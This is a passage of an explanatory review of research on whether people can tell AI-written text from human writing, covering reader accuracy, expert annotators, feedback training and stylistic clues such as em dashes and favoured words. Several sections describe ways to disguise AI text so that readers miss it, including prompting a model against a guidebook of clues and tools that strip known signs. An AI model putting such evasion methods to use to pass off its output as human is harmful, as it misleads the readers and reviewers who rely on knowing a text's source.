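Knowing a subject evidently doesn't guarantee recognising AI writing about it. The surgeons read manuscripts of about 2,500 words in their own field and did little better than the consumers with restaurant reviews. The lecturers did somewhat better, but they mistook 36% of the human excerpts for AI. If one excerpt in ten were AI-generated, only about 15% of the excerpts they flagged would be AI-generated, so most of the students they suspected would have done nothing wrong.

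Of the 21 studies of text in the review, 12 had fewer than 25 readers, and seven of those had fewer than ten. In a group of eight, one reader who scores 98% instead of 50% raises the average by six points. A result from such a small group may describe those readers well, but it is weak evidence about their profession.

Small samples also make the researchers' conclusions hard to compare. In 17 of the 30 studies, which include those on images and voices, researchers doubted that people beat chance, with accuracy between 28% and 67%. In six, they concluded that people do beat it, with accuracy between 61% and 100%. The 67% came from six coaches and athletes who judged training plans, and the 61% from 250 people who judged pictures of faces. Researchers took only the lower score as evidence that people beat chance, largely because that study had more participants.

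For personal statements, essays and academic manuscripts, Ramos calculates an average accuracy of 58%, weighted by the number of readers. This is close to the 59% in TURING, but the lecturers and trainee teachers make up over two thirds of the 178 readers in Ramos's average. Readers in several of these studies also thought the AI documents were better. Ramos concludes that selection committees should stop treating polished prose as a sign of a good candidate, especially since applicants who could pay for editing had an advantage long before ChatGPT.

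His review also has gaps. He searched only one database, Scopus, which he acknowledges may miss work in fast-moving areas of computer science, and he screened only the first 1,200 of 22,541 results.

Readers can also average near chance when some of them are not guessing. In *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?*, Farrell (2026) gave 69 translators three short stories in Italian, two by ChatGPT-4o and one by a person, and asked how likely each was to be AI-generated. The average ratings were inconclusive. About 16% of the translators correctly separated the AI stories from the human one, more than Farrell would expect by chance, but nearly as many got them the wrong way round. An editor who relied on one translator's opinion could not tell which group that translator belonged to.

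### Why the results range so widely

Kalashnikova and colleagues varied genre within a single study, which gives direct evidence that it matters. Comparisons between studies are much less reliable. The Hungarian readers and the participants in *Bot or not* all judged fiction, and their scores ranged from 39% to 66%, but the language, stories and readers also differed. Results for short practical texts are just as uneven. Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues (2023) found that people were right about 76% of answers to an online questionnaire, far more often than the consumers were about restaurant reviews. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices. In every experiment, they identified the source more often than chance but less than 75% of the time.

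It is reasonable to expect longer texts to be easier to judge, and the mathematics of accumulating evidence supports this, but none of these studies isolates the effect of length. The fantasy author Mark Lawrence (2025) ran an informal test on his blog with eight stories of about 350 words, four by ChatGPT and four by professional authors, including himself. He concluded that readers couldn't reliably tell them apart, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*. The 964 voters as a group were right about three stories, wrong about three and undecided about two. Lawrence believes that novellas of 20,000 words would have given a result entirely in favour of the humans, but he couldn't persuade busy authors to write them or enough people to read them.

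In the existing results, how well readers do doesn't depend on length in any simple way. The surgeons were given 2,500 words and scored 54%, while people who judged German chat messages of only 25 words ranked them fairly well. A proper test would use short and long texts by the same writers on the same subjects, and would check that people read to the end, because extra words don't help a reader who skims them.

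**Prompting and selection.** Explicit instructions about style can narrow the gap between AI and human text. In a 2021 study of poetry, Köbis and Mossink found that readers could tell AI poems from human ones when the researchers picked the AI poems at random, but not when a person had picked the best. An employee who asks for three versions of a report and sends the best one is making the same kind of selection. A study that uses a model's first answer to a plain prompt may therefore overestimate how often a manager would recognise the text he receives.

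Studies that deliberately compared models disagree about whether the model affects accuracy. Accuracy in TURING depended on the model, whereas Loth and colleagues found no difference between small and large models, though they had too few human texts to measure recognition properly. Comparing results by date can't show whether recognition is getting harder as models improve, because the studies used different texts as well as different models. Accuracy was 76% in a 2023 study by Lebrun and colleagues and 59% in TURING in 2026, but Jakesch and colleagues had already found only 50 to 52% in a 2023 paper.

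Most of the evidence on which readers do better comes from comparing people who already differ. Participants in *Bot or not* who reported more expertise with AI were right more often, but expertise in fiction gave no such advantage. A few groups of experienced readers have scored far above 59%. These comparisons can't show that using AI improves recognition, because people who use it a lot may differ from others in many ways.

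In one small experiment in Ramos's review, 21 women chatted with a partner who was either a person or an AI. They identified the partner correctly 85% of the time when they had been told that AI might be involved, and 52% of the time when they had not. People in a live chat can ask questions and see how their partner reacts, but readers of a finished report can't, so the size of the effect may be different for them. Still, the result is a reason to treat the 59% in TURING as optimistic for a manager who isn't thinking about AI when he opens a report.

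### How old the models are

Most of these results concern models that are no longer current. The poetry study used ChatGPT-3.5, the surgeons read manuscripts by GPT-4, and both the Italian stories and the exam questions on medical imaging came from GPT-4o. Sears and Weisberg's abstract identifies the AI author only as ChatGPT, a name that has covered many models since 2022. Their paper had come out by early August 2026, so its stories must be older than that, although Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) still presented the experiments as new research in December.

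GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the newest model named in any of these studies. It wrote some of the answers about social situations in the paired study by Zhao and colleagues, and AI Central's *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors* reports that it also wrote the AI stories in Lawrence's test. AI Central says that readers identified three of the eight stories correctly on average, but this seems to be the number of stories that the majority judged correctly rather than a typical reader's score. Lawrence's voters were volunteers who had come to a fantasy author's blog, and eight stories are too few to establish how well people recognise GPT-5's fiction.

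No published test of ordinary readers appears to use a model released in the second half of 2026. Kalashnikova and colleagues presented TURING in May 2026, and Ramos's review covers studies published up to about the end of March. Newer models may be harder to recognise because they follow instructions about style more closely, but readers also see more AI text every month and may be learning its patterns. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers could show new readers the 250 human texts from TURING alongside new AI texts in the same ten genres.

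## Who does better, and can it be taught?

An average of 59% could come from many people who are all slightly better than guessing, or from a few very good readers among many who guess. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) gives the best evidence that very good readers exist. Five people who often use language models for writing and editing read 300 non-fiction articles, half of them AI-generated. Their majority vote was wrong about one of the 300.

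The articles came in five batches of 60. GPT-4o wrote the AI articles in the first batch, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote those in the second. For the third, GPT-4o wrote the articles and then paraphrased them sentence by sentence. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-pro wrote the AI articles in the last two batches, and for the fifth it was instructed to disguise them. The readers never learned which of their answers were right.

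### How Russell and colleagues chose their experts

Five freelancers judged the first batch of articles. Four did not write with language models. One of these had never used them, two had tried them a few times, and one used them daily for other purposes. These four caught 57% of the AI articles but also labelled about 52% of the human articles as AI, which is little better than guessing, although their average confidence was 4 out of 5. The fifth freelancer, who edited AI text every day, made two mistakes in 60 articles.

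Russell and colleagues then looked for more people like the fifth. They found ten freelancers who often used language models, had edited AI text and had a professional background in writing or editing. The freelancers first judged five difficult articles, each of which at most two of the original readers had got right. Five freelancers got at least four of these articles right and went on to judge the rest of the first batch, where four of the five reached the required 90%.

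The experts were therefore chosen partly for their scores on the first 60 articles, so the other 240 are a fairer test. Their average individual accuracy was 95% on the first 60 and 90% on the rest, though the later batches also included text from newer models and disguised text. Their vote was wrong on only one article, which was among the 240.

The table covers all 300 articles, but the four people who did not write with language models read only the first batch. The last column applies each reader's rates to a manager's reports, assuming one in ten is AI-generated.

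| Reader | Detection rate | False positive rate | Accuracy | Detection rate, disguised articles | Share of flagged texts that are AI, if 10% of all texts are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 97% | 7% | 95% | 90% | 62% |
| Expert 2 | 88% | 12% | 88% | 87% | 45% |
| Expert 3 | 59% | 2% | 79% | 0% | 77% |
| Expert 4 | 97% | 6% | 96% | 100% | 64% |
| Expert 5 | 93% | 1% | 96% | 93% | 89% |
| Majority vote of the experts | 99% | 0% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
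| Four people who don't write with models | 57% | 52% | 52% | not tested | 11% |

Individually, the five experts were right 91% of the time on average, far above the public's level but well below the accuracy of their majority vote. Expert 3 missed 25 of the 30 undisguised o1-pro articles and all 30 disguised ones, mostly because the articles' informal style seemed human. The other four outvoted this reader nearly every time. Voting works well when people make different mistakes, and these five paid attention to different clues. Their vote was wrong once in 300 articles, about the rate their individual scores would imply if their errors had been completely independent.

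Ordinary readers gain less from voting. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* cites a 2019 study of product reviews by Garbacea and colleagues, in which individuals were right 67% of the time and the majority of five was right 73% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 79% of the time, so several people must often have misjudged the same reviews.

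The manager at the delivery firm reads alone, so the experts' individual rows matter more to him than their vote. If he were as skilled as Expert 5, nine in ten of the reports he flagged would be AI-written, but if he were only as skilled as Expert 2, fewer than half would be. He would also need time, since the experts got through only 8 to 12 articles an hour, including writing their explanations.

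### What disguise does to the experts

Paraphrasing made almost no difference. The experts caught 95% of the paraphrased articles on average, compared with 93% in the first batch.

To make the last batch a harder test, Russell and colleagues paid the experts to list the clues they relied on, compiled the lists into a guidebook and told o1-pro to write articles that would fool a reader using the guidebook. The experts' vote was still right about all 60 articles, but their average individual accuracy was 83%. Expert 3 called nearly everything human, while Expert 1 became more suspicious and wrongly flagged seven of the 30 human articles as AI-written. This was only one method of disguise, which the researchers devised themselves, and they didn't test the commercial services that promise to make AI text sound human.

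Much of the AI text people come across is probably not disguised. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports that two raters were good at spotting AI-written answers to an online survey. It attributes this mainly to respondents not trying to hide their use of AI, and predicts that the advantage will be temporary.

### Researchers as readers, in nine languages

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) wanted to find the upper limit of human ability, so for *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* they recruited only people who worked on language technology and had experience with AI text. The 19 annotators were six final-year undergraduates, three master's students, six doctoral students and four postdoctoral researchers, and they all judged texts in their native language. The 16 datasets covered nine kinds of text, including news, student essays, peer reviews, Wikipedia articles and tweets, and 11 models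 wrote the AI versions.

The average accuracy of 87.6% isn't directly comparable with the 59% in TURING, because in most of the tests annotators picked the human text from a pair. Under the bell-curve assumptions, 87.6% on pairs corresponds to about 79% on single texts. Only two datasets used single texts, and accuracy was 80% for Russian academic summaries and 50.1% for Arabic tweets. In nearly half of the tests, annotators had also studied labelled examples beforehand.

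In 16 of the 21 tests, a single person did all the judging. For instance, one postdoctoral researcher got the perfect score on Italian news by GPT-4o. But five people judged the same Chinese questions and answers, and each scored 99% or 100%, so the high scores can't all be due to a few exceptional individuals.

Even experts' accuracy depended heavily on the kind of text. One annotator scored 50.7% on Vietnamese Wikipedia articles, despite seeing them in pairs, and 80.3% on Vietnamese news. Wang and colleagues suggest that models imitate Wikipedia well because it is common in their training data, and that tweets are hard to judge because they are short.

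Better prompts removed much of the experts' advantage. The annotators wrote new instructions telling the models to include specific details, avoid formulaic structures and vary the length and tone. When the same people judged new texts from 13 of the datasets, their average accuracy fell to 72.5%. If all of these texts had been shown in pairs, that would correspond to about 66% on single texts, not far above the public's 59%. An employee who knows what gives AI text away could quickly write similar instructions.

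Earlier comparisons also found a large gap between experienced and inexperienced readers. Wang and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Guo and colleagues in which frequent users of language models averaged over 90% accuracy, while people who had rarely or never used them were close to 50%. Both groups had fewer than ten members. But Wang and colleagues also cite a study in which the accuracy of six experts judging answers from the discussion site Reddit ranged from 41% to 94%.

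### Which personal traits matter

Jason Chein and colleagues at Temple University studied what kind of person is good at recognising AI-written text. Their 194 participants took tests of reasoning and self-control and answered questions about empathy and their use of phones and social media. They then judged whether social media posts of about 50 words were written by a person or by AI, and were right 57% of the time. The strongest predictor of success was fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which the team measured with a test of visual patterns. Empathy made little or no difference.

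Heavier users of phones and social media were more likely to mistake AI posts for human ones. Chein's team suggests that exposure to AI text may make it seem more human. But other papers that summarise the research report no link between these habits and overall accuracy. Both findings can be true if heavy users are no worse than other people at telling AI text from human text but need stronger evidence before answering "AI".

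A finding by Loth and colleagues has the same problem. Participants who said they were familiar with fake news tended to judge the source of news fragments more accurately (a correlation of 0.35). But nearly all of the fragments were machine-made, so anyone inclined to answer "machine" would have scored well.

Professional experience with language has helped less than one might expect. Among the translators in Farrell's study, neither years in the profession nor level of education made a significant difference. The four unsuccessful readers in Russell and colleagues' study included a writer and a copywriter. In Fleckenstein and colleagues' (2024) study of English essays, experienced teachers did slightly better than novices, but only when the essays were good. They failed with the weak ones, apparently because they didn't expect a model to write badly on request.

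### What training achieves

The first well-known attempt at training had little success. Clark, August and colleagues (2021) showed people stories, news articles and recipes, and found that untrained readers could not distinguish GPT-3's texts from human ones. They tried three kinds of brief training. One group read advice about which clues were useful or misleading, another saw examples with explanations, and a third compared human and AI versions side by side. Accuracy rose only to about 55%, according to *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025), and only the training with examples had a statistically significant effect. GPT-3 is now very old, so this result is mainly of historical interest.

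Teaching people a list of clues can be unhelpful. In an earlier experiment, Farrell trained 23 postgraduate translation students to look for typical flaws in AI-written Italian. Only two then identified the AI texts correctly. The students found most of the flaws in the human texts too, and half of them said the training was insufficient. Farrell therefore gave the professional translators no training.

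Immediate feedback worked better in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with Czech speakers. The researchers took human texts of many kinds, from fiction to blogs, and had GPT-4o continue each one from the same point as the original author. Each participant judged 17 pairs of texts and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Each pair contained GPT-4o's continuation and the author's, both about 100 words long. The researchers randomly chose who would get feedback after every pair and told nobody which clues to use.

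The group with feedback was right 65.1% of the time and the other group 55.4%. Participants were assigned to the groups at random, so the feedback very likely caused the difference. The 65.1% includes the early pairs, before participants had learned much. In the feedback group, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair. This trend would take a typical participant from roughly 55% at the start to nearly 75% at the end, although scores varied a lot from pair to pair. The group without feedback did not improve, which fits the negligible effect of practice in TURING.

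This is a real gain, but it does not turn people into experts. Scoring 65.1% on pairs is equivalent to about 61% on single texts, roughly what TURING's untrained readers achieved with different and perhaps easier material. The experiment lasted one session and used one model with one prompt, so it can't show whether people keep the skill or whether it works on text from another model. People may do worse on text from a model they don't know, as Expert 2 did in the study by Russell and colleagues. This reader knew ChatGPT's favourite words but had never used Claude, and did worst on Claude's articles, catching 80% of them and wrongly flagging 30% of the human articles in that batch.

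Feedback may help most by bringing people's confidence closer in line with their accuracy. People with and without feedback were equally confident on average, at just over 4 out of 7. Without feedback, however, people were less accurate the more confident they felt, and at the highest level of confidence they did worse than chance. Some were wrong almost every time, probably because they stuck to a mistaken rule. With feedback, nobody was wrong that consistently, and the most confident answers were mostly right. The negative link between confidence and accuracy without feedback was statistically reliable, but the positive link with feedback could still be due to chance.

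The manager's strong feeling that AI wrote a report is therefore poor evidence unless he has tested such feelings against known answers. Ordinary office work rarely gives him that chance. If he wrongly believes that an employee wrote a report herself, he usually won't find out.

The most impressive recent result from someone who had studied how AI text differs from human text comes from a single student. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas, 2026), a student from outside the project judged 120 introductions to linguistics papers. Half were the published originals, and Claude Opus 4.8 had written the other half for the same papers. The student first read a guide to the steps that such introductions usually follow and a short summary of how the models' choices of steps differed from those of human authors. The student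 then judged 108 correctly, mistaking six AI introductions for human ones and six human introductions for AI ones.

Claude Opus 4.8 is much newer than the models in most tests of human readers, so the 90% is good evidence that a person can still recognise undisguised text from a 2026 model in some circumstances. But half of the AI introductions came from a prompt that described the usual steps, which made their structure more rigid and easier to spot. The student caught all 30 of these and 24 of the 30 from a plain prompt.

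It is less clear that the briefing improved the student's result, because Sadallah and colleagues didn't test the student beforehand or compare the result with that of an unbriefed reader. The summary also described patterns in the collection that the 120 introductions came from, so the student's preparation matched the test unusually well. A manager could hardly get a similar summary for reports on late orders written by whichever model his employees use.

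### Why most AI users still can't tell

The experts in the study by Russell and colleagues used AI frequently and were nearly always right. Their results seem to contradict the common claim that most people who use AI can't recognise its writing. However, Milička and colleagues found that how often participants used language models had no effect on their accuracy, with or without feedback.

Differences in what people use the models for explain much of the conflict. Milička and colleagues asked how often participants used a language model, so someone who asked one for recipes or computer code every day would count as a frequent user. The experts used them for writing and most edited text for a living, so they had probably read a lot of AI prose closely enough to notice its recurring patterns. The daily user in finance who did not write with AI was among the unsuccessful readers, but this is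 only one person. To establish that writing with AI improves recognition, researchers would have to assign people to write with it for some months and test them before and after.

Selection explains another part, since only four of ten freelancers with the right background met the standard for experts. With so few candidates, the true share among such freelancers could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Some who failed the preliminary test might also have done well on the full batch, because the test's five articles were unusually hard.

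Voting also lowered the error rate. The five selected experts made one error in 300 when their votes were combined, but each made between 12 and 64 errors individually. They all knew they were looking for AI text, whereas even a skilled reader may not think to check for it when opening an ordinary report.

No published study appears to have measured what share of ordinary users can recognise AI text as well as the experts can. The closest evidence is Farrell's study, in which 11 of 68 translators correctly told AI stories from human ones. However, about six would have succeeded by guessing, and judging one set of three stories is much easier than judging 60 articles with 90% accuracy.

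The public's average accuracy gives a rough upper limit on the share of ordinary readers who are as good as the experts. If some readers in TURING matched the experts' average of 91% and the rest guessed, about 22% would have to be at expert level to produce the overall accuracy of 59%. If the rest were right 55% of the time, the share would be 11%. It could exceed 22% only if many of the other readers did worse than chance. Plausibly, then, between almost none and a fifth of ordinary readers are already this good. It is unknown how many more could reach that level with months of practice and feedback, because the most successful training experiment stopped after 17 pairs.

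## Which clues do readers use, and do they work?

People who do little better than chance usually have reasons for their answers, and many share the same ones. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023) studied those reasons in six experiments with 4,600 participants. People read short profiles of the kind posted on Airbnb, OkCupid (a dating site) and Guru (a marketplace for freelancers). In the three main experiments, real users had written half of the profiles, and GPT-2 or GPT-3, further trained on such profiles, had written the rest.

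Participants were right about 50% to 52% of the profiles. Neither a bonus for accuracy nor feedback after every answer helped, although feedback did help in the later Czech experiment. Participants agreed with one another slightly more often than random guessers would (kappa = 0.07). This agreement can't have come from recognising who wrote the profiles, because accuracy was so close to chance. Participants must have shared some clues that didn't distinguish human-written profiles from AI-written ones.

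Suppose, for example, that every reader answers "human" if a profile mentions family and "AI" if it doesn't, and that 30% of both the human and the AI profiles mention family. The readers will agree about every profile, but they will be right about 30% of the human profiles and 70% of the AI ones. If there are equal numbers of each, their accuracy will be 50%.

Halfway through the task, participants explained one of their answers. About 40% of the explanations concerned content (such as family or life experience), 28% grammar and 24% tone. Since people don't always know why they gave an answer, Jakesch and colleagues also measured about 180 features of the profiles. They checked which features predicted the participants' answers and which predicted whether a person or an AI had written the profile.

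| Feature of the profile | Readers took it as a sign of | It was really a sign of |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | AI | AI |
| Repetition | AI | AI |
| Conversational words | A person | A person |
| Grammatical mistakes | AI | A person |
| Long words | AI | A person |
| Rare word pairs | AI | A person |
| Contractions such as "I'm" | A person | AI |
| First-person pronouns | A person | Neither |
| Family words | A person | Neither |

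The good and bad clues largely cancelled each other out. In a separate task, crowdworkers rated AI profiles as repetitive 12.7% of the time and human profiles 7.1% of the time. They reported grammatical problems in 14.8% of ratings of AI profiles and 19.6% of ratings of human profiles. A reader who answered "AI" only for repetitive profiles would be right about 53% of the time, and a reader who answered "AI" only for profiles with grammatical problems would be right about 48% of the time. A reader who answered "AI" for profiles with either problem would be right almost exactly 50% of the time, assuming that the two problems occur independently.

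Jakesch and colleagues calculate that readers relying only on nonsense and repetition would have been right 58.8% of the time. This slightly overstates how well a single reader would do, because it combines the opinions of two or three crowdworkers on most profiles. The researchers also showed that a writer could exploit the bad clues. They generated many more profiles and used software to pick those that readers would probably take for human. Readers judged these to be human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for profiles by real people.

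Current models rarely write obvious nonsense, so the table is not a guide to recognising AI text today. It does show that people can agree on how AI writes and still be wrong.

### Clues that carry information

Comparisons of large collections of human and AI text find many differences, the most striking of them in vocabulary. For *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) gave GPT-4.1-mini the first halves of 100,000 sentences from English news and compared its endings with the originals. The verb "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the journalists', and "additionally" appeared in 421 of the model's and none of the journalists'. Verbs similar in meaning to "emphasize" were among the model's most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages. A Carnegie Mellon University study led by Alex Reinhart also found large differences. Johndrow reports in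 *Is It Human, or Is It AI?* that versions of ChatGPT used "camaraderie" and "tapestry" about 150 times as often as people writing in the same genre.

These ratios overstate how useful the words are as clues. Juzek checked only the first dozen or so words of each ending, and about 95% of the model's endings did not contain "emphasize". A reader who relied on that word would rarely accuse a person wrongly but would miss nearly all of the AI text.

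The best-known punctuation clue is the em dash, the long dash that sets off part of a sentence. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked 12 models for essays on everyday topics. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1, and two of Meta's Llama models used none. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.2 but ranged from 0.3 to 17.1, so at least one of these authors used em dashes more often than any of the models did. Eight essays are a small sample, but they show that frequent em dashes don't rule out a human author.

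Models also favour certain sentence patterns. Reinhart's team had six models continue extracts of human writing in various genres, adding about 500 words to each. The models used present participial clauses two to five times as often as people did (as in "The depot lost two drivers, *causing* delays across the region"). They also used 1.5 to 2 times as many nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "reduction" from "reduce"). Another familiar pattern is the contrast "it's not just X, it's Y". Bestvater and colleagues found that its frequency on recently published webpages nearly tripled between 2023 and 2026, but only to 2.4 uses per 10,000 words.

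AI text often has less concrete and personal detail. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays written with a model had 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays people wrote alone, partly because arguments from the writer's own experience disappeared. Even when asked for minimal edits, models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%. According to *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), dates are more typical of human text in scientific writing because models produce fewer references and often remove them when improving a draft.

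In the delivery firm's report, the sentence about six customers who complained to the employee is specific, while the remark that depots often run short of drivers is general. But the sentence about the northern depot losing two drivers in March is just as specific, and the chatbot wrote it from the employee's notes. Specific details are therefore better evidence of where the information came from than of who chose the words. Readers still have to check them, because a model can make details up.

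Uniformity is harder to use as a clue. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that people use a larger vocabulary than models and vary their phrases more. The phrase "one of the most" occurs 2,787 times in its AI texts and 870 times in its large collection of human texts. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) links the launch of ChatGPT to a sharp fall in how much online texts differ from one another in complexity. A customer with a single report can't see this similarity between texts. A manager who reads reports from a dozen employees might notice that they have begun to sound alike, but still wouldn't know which employees had used a model.

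The broadest test of such clues is by El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*. They measured 284 features in texts by people and 30 models, covering ten kinds of writing, and trained a simple program to tell the two apart. On new kinds of text by GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the program scored 0.81 on a scale where 1 means that every label is right. Using only three measures of how varied the vocabulary was, it scored 0.89. The other 281 features had lowered the score because patterns the program learned from one set of texts did not hold in another. Extra clues misled readers in the study by Jakesch and colleagues in much the same way.

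Readers cannot simply judge by vocabulary, though. Some measures of variety change with the length of a text, so differences in length may explain part of the result. The difference can also reverse. Laubrock found that AI messages imitating a private group chat had a more varied vocabulary than the students' own messages.

### Why clues stop working

A clue that works one year may be useless two years later. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, traced AI-associated words through 14,262 papers from CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. The table combines their figures with those of Bestvater and colleagues for webpages published since ChatGPT's release. The last row comes from Czuma's *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026), which examined the discussion sections of 69,632 medical preprints (papers posted before peer review).

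| Clue | Texts | Start | 2024 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Delve", per 10,000 words | CHI papers | 0.07 (2022) | 0.64 | 0.06 (2026) |
| "Underscore", per 10,000 words | CHI papers | 0.12 (2022) | 0.83 | 1.23 (2026) |
| Em dashes, per 10,000 words | Webpages | 5.8 (early 2023) | 5.3 | 11.2 (early 2026) |
| "Not just X, it's Y", per 10,000 words | Webpages | 0.9 (early 2023) | 1.9 | 2.4 (early 2026) |
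| Share of papers with an em dash in the discussion | Medical preprints | 4.2% (before ChatGPT) | 8.0% | 20.3% (2025) |

"Delve" became famous as a sign of AI but had fallen back to its old level by 2026, while "underscore" kept rising. Of the 17 words that Kosch and colleagues took from earlier research, 11 had more than doubled in frequency by 2024, but only six were still above double their old level in 2026. "Delve" also rose in papers that never mentioned language models, so the rise didn't come only from papers quoting AI output.

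Even at its peak, "delve" appeared only about once in 16,000 words, so a two-page report would almost never contain it. The em dash is more common but still weak evidence about a single text. About a fifth of the 2025 medical papers with an em dash would have had one anyway, assuming researchers' own habits had not changed. Czuma presents the dash as a measure of change across many papers and warns against using it to judge a single paper.

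**New models.** Developers change how their models write, sometimes from one version to the next. Freeburg counted 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words for GPT-4.1 but 1.4 for the later GPT-5.4. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) notes that published studies usually test earlier generations of models, while a company may release or update several models within a month.

The most detailed figures for recent models come from Graphite, a marketing company. Its study *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) compared 10,000 human articles with 90,000 that nine models wrote on the same topics. GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT, and Claude Opus 5 used them about as often as people. A dash is therefore better evidence of a human author than of Astra, and readers who still treat it as a sign of AI would usually be wrong about Astra.

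Astra also used a set of well-known AI words and phrases 29% less often than people did, but it used corrections such as "rather than" and "not simply" 12 times as often. Claude Opus 5 used "less like a … and more like" about 105 times as often as people did, and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to use formal transitions such as "furthermore". Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, shared only 45% of the habits that Druck found in them.

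These counts cover only online articles, and a marketing company has an interest in attracting attention to them. But academic studies of other texts support the general pattern. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), reviews by six models formed six distinct clusters. El Attar and colleagues' program scored 0.74 on average when they trained and tested it on the same family of models, but 0.62 when they trained it on other families. One of Russell and colleagues' expert readers also had trouble with an unfamiliar model.

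Long words are an unreliable clue. Participants in Jakesch's experiments took them as a sign of AI, which was wrong for profiles written by GPT-2 and GPT-3. It would have been a better guess for the dense, noun-heavy style that Reinhart's team found in ChatGPT. When Laubrock tested language models as readers of chat messages, most of them treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI. The opposite was true of these messages, where current models had been instructed to sound like a group chat. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype from what people write about AI, but the data can't confirm this.

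**Editing.** Once a clue is well known, people can remove it. When Freeburg told four models not to use em dashes, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stopped completely, while GPT-4.1 went from 11.5 per 1,000 words to 3.9. Removing a whole list of clues takes little more effort. Wikipedia's editors maintain a public page of signs of AI writing, and a free tool called Humanizer uses it as a list of things to delete. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 63,400 users had starred the tool on the software site GitHub by November 2026. Editing may also explain part of the fall in "delve", though newer models may just use the word less.

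People also pick up words from the models. Juzek took the 20 words that GPT-4.1-mini overused most in each language and looked for them in real news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, their use rose by 15.1% on average, while the use of comparison words fell by 4.5%. This is only weak evidence of imitation, because journalists may have used AI to write some of the articles. The evidence from speech is more convincing. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite research in which the use of words typical of ChatGPT rose abruptly in spontaneous speech within two years of its release. Kosch and colleagues cite a similar finding for academics talking on podcasts.

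Some of the change would probably have happened without AI. In the CHI papers, long words were already becoming more common in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. After 2023, the papers' vocabulary became more varied and the variation in sentence length stayed the same, so the prose did not become more uniform by either measure.

When people edit clues out of AI text, the detection rate falls for readers who rely on those clues. The false positive rate also rises as people start to write like the models. For example, an employee who has read a lot of chatbot prose may write "underscore" in a report that she worded entirely herself.

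### Text that doesn't fit its setting

People in different settings can also look for opposite clues. Morgenstern and colleagues collected 11,882 tags that English Wikipedia editors placed between October 2024 and September 2026 to warn that a page might contain AI-generated text. Editors gave reasons for 6,046 of the tags. The researchers compared these reasons with 74 surveys of high school and university students in Vermont, who described what AI writing is like and which signs reveal it.

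More than 90% of the students said they could at least sometimes recognise AI text, but their clues contradicted each other. Some mentioned flowery language and long sentences, others plain words and short sentences. Some took mistakes as a sign of AI, while others were suspicious of text without any. One student described AI writing as extremely formal in its grammar and also full of grammatical errors.

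The students agreed most that AI writing is neutral, associating it with a lack of emotion and a "refusal to commit to an opinion". Wikipedia editors looked for the opposite, giving reasons such as "promotional tone" and "too enthusiastic".

Morgenstern and colleagues attribute this to what readers expect in each setting. An encyclopedia article should be neutral, so enthusiasm stands out. In a conversation between friends, people expect feelings and opinions, so careful neutrality seems odd. The researchers call this mismatch "pragmatic infelicity", meaning that the wording is correct but doesn't suit the occasion. Respondents often described AI text as "too" detailed or "overly" friendly, which suggests that they objected to more detail or friendliness than the setting called for, not to detail or friendliness in general.

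This account is plausible, and it means that the students and the editors could both be right, because they were thinking of different texts. A model might well be too cautious in a conversation and too enthusiastic in an encyclopedia. Reinhart says of his own results that people adapt their style to the situation, while models don't necessarily. If so, a style that doesn't suit the setting is a real clue. But people misjudge settings too, and a newcomer who writes a Wikipedia page about their own company may sound promotional without any help from AI.

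The study can't show how often a poor fit leads to the right answer, because nobody checked whether the tagged pages were AI-generated. Three editors also placed about 70% of the tags, so the reasons largely reflect the habits of a few people. Many of the later reasons contain little about the text. In January and February 2026, 63% to 78% of tags came with an explanation of at least four words, but by August and September only 20% to 26% did, as editors increasingly just linked to a noticeboard where others had discussed suspected AI text. This trend still appeared when the researchers excluded the three busiest editors, although it started later.

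The student survey is small, and its questions were mostly about AI writing in general, so it shows what students believe they look for rather than what they notice while reading. One question did include a short exchange in which someone replies to a comment with "this feels very chatgpt". Some students took this as a way of dismissing the commenter's opinion rather than a judgement about who wrote the comment.

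If readers do mostly react to writing that doesn't fit its context, the manager at the delivery firm would have trouble noticing the chatbot's work. He expects a report on late orders to be tidy, formal and impersonal, which is close to how many models write without special instructions. The same sentences would probably seem strange to him in a text message from the employee.

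## Do writers know which words came from the model?

The employee at the delivery firm saw the chatbot's replies, so if the manager asks which parts came from AI, she can try to remember instead of looking for clues in the style. One claim is that most writers like her can't identify which phrases in their own text came from a model.

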